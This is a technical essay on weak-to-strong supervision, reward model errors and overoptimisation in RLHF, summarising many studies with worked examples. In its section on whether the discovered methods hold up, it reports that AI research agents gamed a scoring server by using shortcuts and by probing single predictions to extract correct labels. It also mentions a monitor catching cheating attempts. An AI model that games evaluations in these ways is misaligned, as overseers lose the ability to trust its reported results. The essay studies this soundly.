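In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for better methods. The labeller was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The task was to pick the better of two chat responses. Training pairs came from the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test also included pairs from two other datasets. The student took both responses as input together, whereas a reward model scores each one separately.

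Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 agent-hours in total) and reached 0.97. Computing and model fees came to about $18,000. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague research direction. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR.

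One of their methods, EM Posterior, scored 0.78. It estimates how likely the labeller is to be wrong on each pair and corrects the labels accordingly:

1. Before any training, the student judges each pair several times, for example with three differently worded prompts and the responses in both orders. The average shows which response it leans towards, and the spread shows how stable that view is.
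2. A small statistical model estimates the labeller's error rates for each pair. It uses the labeller's confidence, the student's average view, the spread, and whether student and labeller agree. Its settings are those that make the observed weak labels most probable.
3. Bayes' rule combines the student's view with the weak label, giving more weight to the label where the labeller appears reliable.
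4. The student trains on the resulting probabilities. Its improved predictions then feed into a new estimate of the error rates, and the cycle runs twice.

Suppose the labeller picks B over A, but the student initially gives A a 70% chance of being better. Suppose also that, on pairs like this, the labeller picks the plausible answer, here B, 60% of the time when it is worse and 90% of the time when it is better. The corrected chance that A is better is 0.7 × 0.6 / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9), or 61%, so the method rejects the label. If the labeller picked B only 10% of the time when it was worse, the chance would be 21% and the method would keep the label.

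This calculation uses no ground-truth labels, so the estimated error rates depend on the student's own predictions for the pairs. If the student also ranks B higher, the method will count the labeller's mistake as correct. This is a practical instance of Li and Cai's result that one cannot, in general, tell from unlabelled data which errors a student will inherit.

Another method, CCS + Evolution Strategy, scored 0.93 and relies even more on the student. It first shows the student each pair in both orders and searches the student's activations for a direction that consistently separates the two responses. This search uses no labels, so the method then takes "better" to be whichever end of the direction matches the majority of the weak labels. Pairs where the direction and the weak label agree get a high weight, and the rest get almost none. The student then trains briefly on a sample drawn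 with those weights.

The next stage uses no labels. The program tries small random changes to the student's adjustable parameters. It then moves the parameters in the directions that make the student's answers on 200 unlabelled pairs more confident and less dependent on the order of the responses. It repeats the whole procedure 16 times and averages the predictions after removing the extremes.

A student can be fully confident and perfectly consistent without being accurate, for example if it always prefers the longer response. The high score on this dataset suggests that pretraining had already made the right distinction prominent.

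### Do the discovered methods hold up elsewhere?

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' best ideas from chat preferences and applied them to two new tasks, judging whether solutions to maths problems and to coding problems were correct. They could retune settings but not change either method. The better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where the human-tuned result was about half as high. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its heavy reliance on the student's untrained judgements, which were much weaker on code.

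These results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had unlimited access to the scoring server while developing their methods. The researchers acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so some of the 0.97 may come from choosing methods that happened to score well.

Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the labeller and had the student choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs against tests, and also grouped solutions by the model that had written them to work out which groups were more often correct. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the run with the highest score. Agents also extracted correct labels from the server by changing the prediction for a single test example and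 checking whether PGR rose.

Anthropic detected these entries and disqualified them, but the researchers had predicted none of the tricks. Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on harder problems did not expose the shortcuts in maths and code, because the same patterns held in the harder problems.

The team also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The score on a held-out evaluation rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the student's initial judgements, which were too close to 50% to correct the labels. In the earlier calculation, if the student gives A a 52% chance instead of 70%, the corrected chance is 42%, and the wrong label stands. They had asked the student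 for a one-word choice between the responses, and suggest that letting it reason first might give a stronger signal.

In its summary, Anthropic calls the method it tried on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account that method was EM Posterior, which scored well below the best. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97. In later work, Anthropic had agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, such as deception and sycophancy, and a monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 transcripts.

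### Preference shift

A reward model may learn what people want from a response, or only the preferences specific to one dataset. Testing it on more pairs from the same dataset cannot distinguish these possibilities. Le and colleagues therefore trained labellers and students on one dataset and tested them on others meant to capture the same broad quality. They used no data from the test dataset in training. Three of their datasets were about helpfulness and three were about harmlessness.

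Preference datasets can differ in response length and in how people labelled them. The preferred response averages 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. HelpSteer3's labels come from graded ratings by several people, while Anthropic's come from choices between two responses.

Le and colleagues measure the results with three differences in accuracy. Weak-to-strong raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the labeller's on the source dataset, and absolute out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on a new dataset. The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any amount by which the student is less accurate than the labeller on the source. If a student is 5 points more accurate than its labeller on the new dataset but 3 points less accurate on the source, its net score is 2.

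The table gives the percentage accuracy of models trained on HelpSteer3. "Plain" students trained directly on the weak labels, and "anchored" students used a remedy explained below.

| Model family | Tested on | Labeller | Plain student | Anchored student | Strong model on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | HelpSteer3 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
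| Llama | UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen | HelpSteer3 | 75.7 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| Qwen | Anthropic Helpful | 59.4 | 59.4 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| Qwen | UltraFeedback | 67.4 | 67.6 | 72.1 | 71.9 |

The plain Llama student beat its labeller by 1.7 points on HelpSteer3, but it was right only 54% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness data, little better than guessing. Other students did well on their source data but fell below their labellers on new data. For example, a Qwen student trained with the confidence loss on PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, beat its labeller there by 1.2 points but trailed it by 0.4 on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

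The weak labels caused only a small part of this loss. On a new dataset, the average plain student scored 6.4 points lower than a strong model trained on that dataset's own correct labels. A strong model trained on correct labels from the source dataset still scored 5.2 points lower. Labellers also lost accuracy on new data, so plain students still beat them in 22 of the 24 transfers. The students' average lead was 2.4 points across all 24 transfers, compared with 1.2 points on the source datasets. Accuracy on the source dataset is therefore a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere, but students' lead over their labellers held up better on new data than the paper's title, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, suggests.

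Le and colleagues suspect that fitting weak labels pulls the student's internal representations towards features peculiar to the source dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the student from before this training. For every response, it adds to the loss a small multiple of the squared distance between the two models' final-layer activations. The student can still learn from the labels, but the added term discourages it from moving away from what it learned in pretraining. The frozen copy adds about 14% to training time and isn't needed afterwards.

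Anchoring cut the average loss due to weak labels on new datasets from 1.15 points to 0.23. It had little effect on the other 5.2 points of loss, which come from differences between the datasets. For Llama models trained on UltraFeedback, anchoring raised the student's lead over its labeller on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.6 to 4.4 points. Anchored Llama reward models also picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses 2.2 percentage points more often than plain ones, averaged over three training sources.

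The anchor did not always help. With Llama models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, it reduced the student's lead on HelpSteer3 from 4.6 to 2.1 points. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its labeller on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and neither a stronger anchor nor one attached to the middle layers fixed this. In that case, even the strong model trained on correct labels did worse than the small labeller. The two datasets seem to reward different things, so a student cannot learn the preferences in one from labels on the other.

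A related problem arises when the labeller is working on unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a labeller on clean photographs and had it label distorted ones. The student did worse than the labeller on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion.

A mismatch in the labeller's training data did less damage with preferences. In one test, a labeller trained on helpfulness comparisons labelled harmlessness comparisons for a student trained with DPO, and GPT-4o judged the student's responses. That student recovered 22% of the gap, and a student whose labeller was trained on harmlessness comparisons recovered 23%. But the first student had three times as much training data, which may have hidden some of the damage from the mismatch.

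Jeon and colleagues raised the 22% to 59% with RAVEN, a method that uses three labellers. The student starts with examples where all three agree, and training then adjusts the student and each labeller's weight together. In their image experiments, the most accurate labeller usually ended up with the highest weight, although training used no ground-truth labels. However, the labellers differed only in their random seeds, and reweighting cannot remove an error they all share.

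### When PGR misleads

PGR is unstable when the labeller and the ceiling model are almost equally accurate. Le and colleagues report a PGR of 1,537.5% for the Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss. The labeller was right on 87.97% of the test pairs, the ceiling model on 88.05% and the student on 89.20%, so the student's gain over the labeller (1.23 points) was about 15.4 times the ceiling model's gain (0.08 points). With 1,222 test pairs, 0.08 points is about one pair. If the ceiling model had got two fewer pairs right, the PGR would have been about −1,500%.

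All four methods tested there had a PGR above 1,000%. SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons for each label and the weak model makes the final choice, had the highest, at about 4,200%. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the same student scored 8.5 points below its labeller. Raw differences in accuracy are more stable and easier to interpret than PGR, so Le and colleagues report both.

Two students can also have the same PGR and make very different mistakes. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measure the share of the student's errors in which the student is confident and the labeller is close to undecided. They call these errors "blind-spot deception", though the measure does not involve any intent to deceive. The student cannot have copied its confidence from the labeller, because the labeller had almost none.

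They compared four ways of training the labeller and the student on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, some with reinforcement learning and some with only supervised fine-tuning. Of the quantities they examined, the variance of the student's scores was most strongly associated with these errors. They propose using this variance as an early warning, since a developer can compute it without knowing which answers are correct.

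## How does reinforcement learning act on a reward model's errors?

The reward model in the worked example ranks 83% of pairs correctly, but a policy trained on it can give a wrong answer 94% of the time. Whether that happens depends mainly on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The optimal policy under the standard objective has an exact formula, so we can calculate the effect of a labelling error at each value of β.

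### The best policy for a given penalty

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

Now multiply each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

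Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. DPO solves the same equation for the score, which is why it can use $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of a reward model.

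Suppose the score is the true reward $r^*$ plus an error $\varepsilon$. The best policy is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r^*(y)/\beta\big)\,\exp\big(\varepsilon(y)/\beta\big)$$

The error therefore changes a response's odds exponentially. Overrating a response by one point multiplies its odds against a correctly scored one by 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. An error shared by every response to a prompt has no effect, because it cancels when we divide by $Z$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about best-of-n selection, where adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

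### The worked example under reinforcement learning

The fitted scores put B, the plausible wrong answer, 0.41 points ahead of A, the right one. A careful labeller who preferred A 70% of the time would have put A 0.85 points ahead. The gap is therefore off by 1.25 points, which multiplies the odds of B over A by 3.5 at β = 1 and by about 276,000 at β = 0.1.

The formula gives these policies:

| β | A (right) | B (plausible) | C (plainly wrong) | Average score | KL from reference |
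|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 1.14 | 0 |
| 1 | 66% | 25% | 9% | 2.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 36% | 1% | 2.32 | 0.71 |
| 0.29 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 0% | 2.58 | 1.97 |

At β = 1, training works as the developer wanted: it mostly removes C, which the labeller judged correctly, and right answers rise from 40% to 66%. With a weaker penalty, little of C is left to remove, and the policy shifts from A to B. Below a β of about 0.23, the policy gives the right answer less often than before training. The average score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

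When β falls slightly, a response gains probability if its score is above the policy's current average and loses probability if its score is below. A's score of 2.20 is above the initial average of 1.14, so A's share rises at first. As C's share shrinks, the average rises, reaching 2.20 when β is about 0.79. A's share peaks there at 67%. At lower values of β, only B scores above the average, so A's share falls.

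If the labeller preferred A to B even 55% of the time, A would have the highest score, and its share would rise to 74% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.1 instead of falling. The labeller would still underrate A compared with the careful one, but not by enough to put B above A. The two weak labellers are almost equally accurate, choosing the right answer in 82% and 84% of pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer.

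Making B rarer delays the problem but doesn't remove it. If the reference model gave B only 0.1% of the time instead of 10%, B would overtake A at a β of 0.07 instead of 0.29. But the formula describes the end point of training, and real training runs for a limited number of steps. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a simplified kind of policy, errors on responses the starting policy rarely produces have little effect on a fixed-length training run.

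### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers had often seen scores rise while quality fell, but measuring this takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers. They called it the gold reward model and treated its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of those labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on each small reward model with PPO and scored its responses with both the small model and the gold one.

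The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the gain in gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that this curve fitted well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ controls the early gains and $b$ controls how quickly they erode. The curve peaks at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$ and returns to zero when $d$ is $e$ times larger, so the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The formula can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope goes to infinity. Best-of-n selection follows a differently shaped curve.

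Larger reward models had the same $a$ but a smaller $b$, so the decline started later. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

With less preference data, the gold score peaked lower and the gap between the two scores was wider. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and training a language model on them brought little improvement. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training the reward model for four passes over the same comparisons didn't.

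Gao and colleagues also considered which kinds of error could make the gold score fall. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for noise, but the expected true reward still rises, at a rate of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

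per point of score. If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of true reward. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less efficient but cannot cause a decline. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was fitted to. If longer answers are always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

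In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, states instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance.

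The experiment did not include weak labels in the sense used here. The gold model always picked the response it scored higher, so every label was correct, and the small models' errors came from limited data and capacity. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that any systematic error by the labeller would be an additional source of overoptimisation.

### Later tests of the curves

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, they argue, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

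$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The reasoning treats responses as random draws from a normal distribution of quality. The best of $n$ draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the average. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so they can't identify a response much better than the best of $2M$ draws. A policy that moves further than about $\log M$ from the reference model therefore gains nothing further and risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons raises $\log M$ by only 0.69.

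The test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, but plain $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger reward models. The experiment is good evidence that extra data brings slowly diminishing gains, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

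Aouad and colleagues also drew labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that 33.6% of them contradicted the gold model's ranking. The peak followed the same pattern, with a slightly looser fit. These errors fall mostly on pairs with similar gold scores and never favour the worse response more than half the time, so the result doesn't extend to a labeller who usually prefers the worse response. They also selected from or reweighted 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model instead of training a policy.

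Gao and colleagues also predicted the effect of repeatedly refitting the reward model to labels on the policy's latest responses. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds should add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, although most methods gained little after the third round and some overoptimisation remained.

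Refitting the reward model worked best when it used the labels from all rounds and the policy restarted from its original state each time. Policies that continued from an overoptimised one often failed to recover. But the new labels in each round came from the gold model, whereas a weak labeller would repeat its mistake in every round.

The same rise and fall occurs when a language model scores responses against a list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge not used in training, also scored the responses. On a separate set of health questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. If the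 training judge were merely too generous by a fixed amount, the two judges' scores would have risen and fallen together.

Judges that choose between two responses have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating new pairs of stories for a judge to compare. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before choosing, the policy reached an Elo rating of 803 under a larger reference judge. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, and a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge had overtaken it, at 542. *RePO* (2025) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits win rates for a method without a separate reward model.

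A decline isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score* cites work that describes four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. The worked example produces steady improvement if the labeller prefers A to B 55% of the time, and a rise followed by a fall if the figure is 40%. An immediate decline would occur only if the right answer scored below the reference model's average from the start.

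### Distribution shift between the two stages

As the policy moves away from the responses used to fit the reward model, high-scoring errors become more common. In the worked example, the reward model's accuracy on pairs of a right and a wrong answer is 83% for responses from the reference model and 27% for responses from the policy trained at β = 1. The accuracy falls because most of the policy's wrong answers are B, and at β = 0.29 it is close to zero. The reward model is the same in each case. At β = 1, the policy is still much better than the reference model.

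Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this shift in simulated robot tasks where they knew the true reward. For a task in which a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon, they fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons, and it ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly. A policy trained on it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In another task, where an arm had to reach a target, the reward model ranked 96.6% of pairs correctly, but the policy succeeded in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% with the true reward.

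The feeding failure arose because the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training examples, so moving it further back was nearly always an improvement. The reward model learned to reward backward movement instead of closeness to the mouth. It therefore gave very high scores to a spoon that went past the mouth and behind the person's head. The test pairs came from the same kind of data as the training pairs, so they did little to expose the fault.

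Tien and colleagues then added labelling errors by having the simulated labeller choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which made fewer than 3% of its labels wrong. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse. To see why, Tien and colleagues measured how far each fitted reward was from the true one using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences with no effect on which policy is best. A distance of 0 means the two rewards are equivalent.

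| Labels used for fitting | Distance on the fitting data | Distance on the data the policy visited |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Some errors | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward fitted to noisy labels looked closer to the true reward than the other reward did on the data used for fitting, but it was further from the true reward on the data the policy visited. A developer comparing the two on the fitting data would have chosen the worse one.

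The differences are modest and come from a single task, averaged over three runs. The reward models were small networks with no pretraining, so a language model might do better. Still, the finding fits Wu's observation that reward models for text depend more on response length as labels get noisier. Averaging out random label noise on familiar responses may therefore be of limited help once the policy starts producing unfamiliar ones.

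### Errors that defeat a KL penalty

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose a response from the reference model scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, which is a heavy tail. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. If a policy behaves exactly like the reference model, except that it produces such a response once in a thousand times, its average score rises by at least 1 point, but the KL divergence is only about 0.013. If it instead produces scores above a million once in a million times, its average score rises by at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.00003. A policy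 can therefore reach any average score with almost no KL divergence by producing rarer and more extreme scores.

If the extreme scores are due to error, the true reward barely changes, because the policy gives ordinary responses nearly all the time. Raising β doesn't help. The normalising constant $Z$ in the formula for the best policy is the reference model's average of $\exp(r/\beta)$. With a heavy tail, this average is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum.

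If scores have an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, producing scores above 1,000 one time in a thousand requires a KL divergence of about 1, and aiming for higher scores does not reduce it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

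They then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, so their tail was light. They also searched for sequences of tokens with unusually high scores. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.026 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They couldn't search every possible response, but heavy tails seem an unlikely explanation for the declines measured so far.

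Kwa and colleagues suggest that the decline Gao and colleagues measured came instead from dependence between the error and the true reward. In one of their examples, only the variance of the error depends on true quality. Quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the average have a random error with a variance of 4, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so strong optimisation brings quality back to the average.

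The worked example has only three answers, all with finite scores, so it has no tails. The right answer becomes less likely in that example because the labeller's error favours one particular wrong answer.

### Wrong answer keys

Some errors that look much worse do little damage. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer against a key and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer for a share of the problems. They usually trained on 2,048 problems and tested on new ones.

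Most models did about as well with up to 30% of the answer keys wrong as they did with correct keys. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% wrong. But once half the keys were wrong, Llama models got worse at maths and science, and Qwen models got worse at graph problems.

If the key in the worked example wrongly listed B, B would earn 1 and the other answers 0, and at β = 0.1 the best policy would give B more than 99.9% of the time. The error needn't spread to other problems, though. Correct keys all reward sound reasoning, while the usual mistakes on different problems may have little in common, so the policy may not learn any general habit from wrong keys. Rahman and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

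Other results from the same experiments make the tolerance less surprising. With 70% of 2,048 keys wrong, 614 are still right, and Qwen models needed far fewer. Training on 8 correctly marked problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on a standard maths test by about 30 points. Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes did as well as correct ones, so part of the improvement may not come from the keys.

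The model's earlier training also matters. On maths, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast however many answer keys were wrong, which suggests it was memorising answers. After further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuning on worked reasoning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved even with 70% of the keys wrong.

Rewards that the policy could influence had much worse effects. In one test, Rahman and colleagues replaced the answer key with a majority vote, rewarding responses that matched the model's own most common answer. This helped the Qwen models specialised in maths, but other models failed. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding the model for its own certainty led to collapse in every setting.

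A wrong entry in an answer key rewards one particular answer to one problem, but a model rewarded for matching a majority vote can earn that reward on every problem by always giving the same answer. A reward model that has learned to favour confident wrong answers offers a similar shortcut, because sounding confident raises the score on any prompt.

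## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

More accurate reward models tend to produce better policies, but the relation is loose and sometimes reverses. Accuracy here means pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which a reward model gives the better response the higher score. It is the usual way to compare reward models because it needs only preference labels and little compute. A more direct test is to train a policy with each reward model and judge the results, which *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the gold standard but prohibitively expensive.

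### What accuracy leaves out

In the worked example, the reference model gives answer A (right) 40% of the time, B (plausible but wrong) 10% and C (plainly wrong) 50%. Suppose one reward model ranks them B, A, C from best to worst, and another ranks them C, A, B. On a test that compares A with B and A with C, both reward models are 50% accurate.

If we now draw two answers from the reference model and keep the one with the higher score, the reward model that overrates B gives us A whenever neither draw is B and at least one is A, which happens 0.9² − 0.5² = 56% of the time. With the reward model that overrates C, we get A 0.5² − 0.1² = 24% of the time. A single draw from the reference model is A 40% of the time, so choosing between two draws helps with the first reward model but makes things much worse with the second.

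Weighting the test pairs by how often the reference model produces them would distinguish the two reward models, which would score 83% and 17%. But the right weights change during training because the policy's mix of answers changes.

With weak labels, test accuracy can also favour the wrong reward model, because the test labels usually come from the same labeller as the training labels. The weak labeller in the example prefers B to A 60% of the time and A to C 90% of the time. On pairs of a right and a wrong answer from the reference model, a reward model that ranks B first agrees with this labeller 85% of the time. A reward model with the correct ranking agrees only 82% of the time, so a developer who chose by test accuracy would choose the faulty one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that evaluating the trained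 policy instead has the same problem if the same kind of human approval is used for both training and evaluation.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Accuracy also treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. In their April 2026 analysis, Shang and colleagues sort reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes PPO. They study a softmax policy, which gives each response a number called a logit and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. In the simplest case, where training on one response doesn't affect the logits of others, each logit changes at the rate

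$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \bar r\,\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average score. A response's logit therefore rises only if its score is above average, and it rises faster if the response is already common.

Many errors are benign by this account. In the worked example, C scores 0 and the initial average is 1.14. If the reward model gave C 1 point instead, the average would rise to 1.64, so C would still be below average and lose probability. The errors on rare responses mentioned in the previous section are benign too. The familiar harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one, as the reward model does with B.

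Beneficial errors are the surprising category. Shang and colleagues illustrate them with five possible outputs: the best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the other three have −1. In one version, the starting policy gives the best output 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% and each bad one 15%, so the average reward is exactly 0. The best output's logit grows at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the mediocre output's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The mediocre output gains so quickly that the best output's probability falls at first, even though every reward is correct. Once the policy gives the mediocre output nearly all the time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the updates become small, so training stalls.

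If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the average reward drops to −0.9. Only the best output is now above average, so the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that if the best output starts with probability $p$, training with this error takes time of order $1/p$ at most, whereas training on the true reward takes at least order $1/p^{14/13}$. The difference grows without limit as $p$ shrinks.

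The same mechanism makes some apparently mild errors harmful. The previous section's example improved greatly when the labeller preferred A to B 55% of the time, because A then had the highest score. But suppose the problem is harder, and the reference model gives B 40% of the time and A only 10%. A still scores highest, at 2.20 against 2.00 for B, but B's logit initially grows more than three times as fast. A policy trained for a limited time could end up giving mostly B. So on hard problems, a weak labeller can do damage by rating the wrong answer too close to the right one, even if it still prefers the right one.

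The proofs use a strongly simplified setting with a single prompt, a policy whose logits are linear in its parameters, and exact gradients instead of estimates from sampled responses. The stalling theorem also assumes that the outputs share no features. If the best and mediocre outputs have similar features, learning one can help with the other, and the stall may disappear. If their features are opposed, the policy may never reach the best output.

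An experiment with real language models gives some support to the idea that underrating middling responses can produce a better policy. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, for example to begin with a verb and to start each word with the next letter of the alphabet. When one instruction was much easier from the outset, giving half a point for each could leave the policy following only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both taught the policy both instructions in half of the runs and neither in the rest. Underrating middling responses is therefore risky if good responses are rare, and a weak labeller is unlikely to do it while still recognising the best ones.

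### Thirteen reward models and four language models

To test how well a reward model's accuracy predicts how well the trained policy performs, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 public reward models. The prompts came from UltraFeedback. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, both to supply the labels for measuring accuracy and to score the trained policies. The 13 reward models' scores varied widely on *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) in which a reward model must usually pick the one correct response out of four.

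The table shows five of the 13. The last four columns give the change in true reward after training.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Accuracy on training prompts | Llama 3B | Llama 1B | OLMo 1B | Qwen 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias 8B | 64.8 | 86.4% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 2.19 |
| GRM 3B | not listed | 85.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 2.26 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 39.0 | 82.8% | 0.22 | −1.95 | 0.28 | −0.97 |
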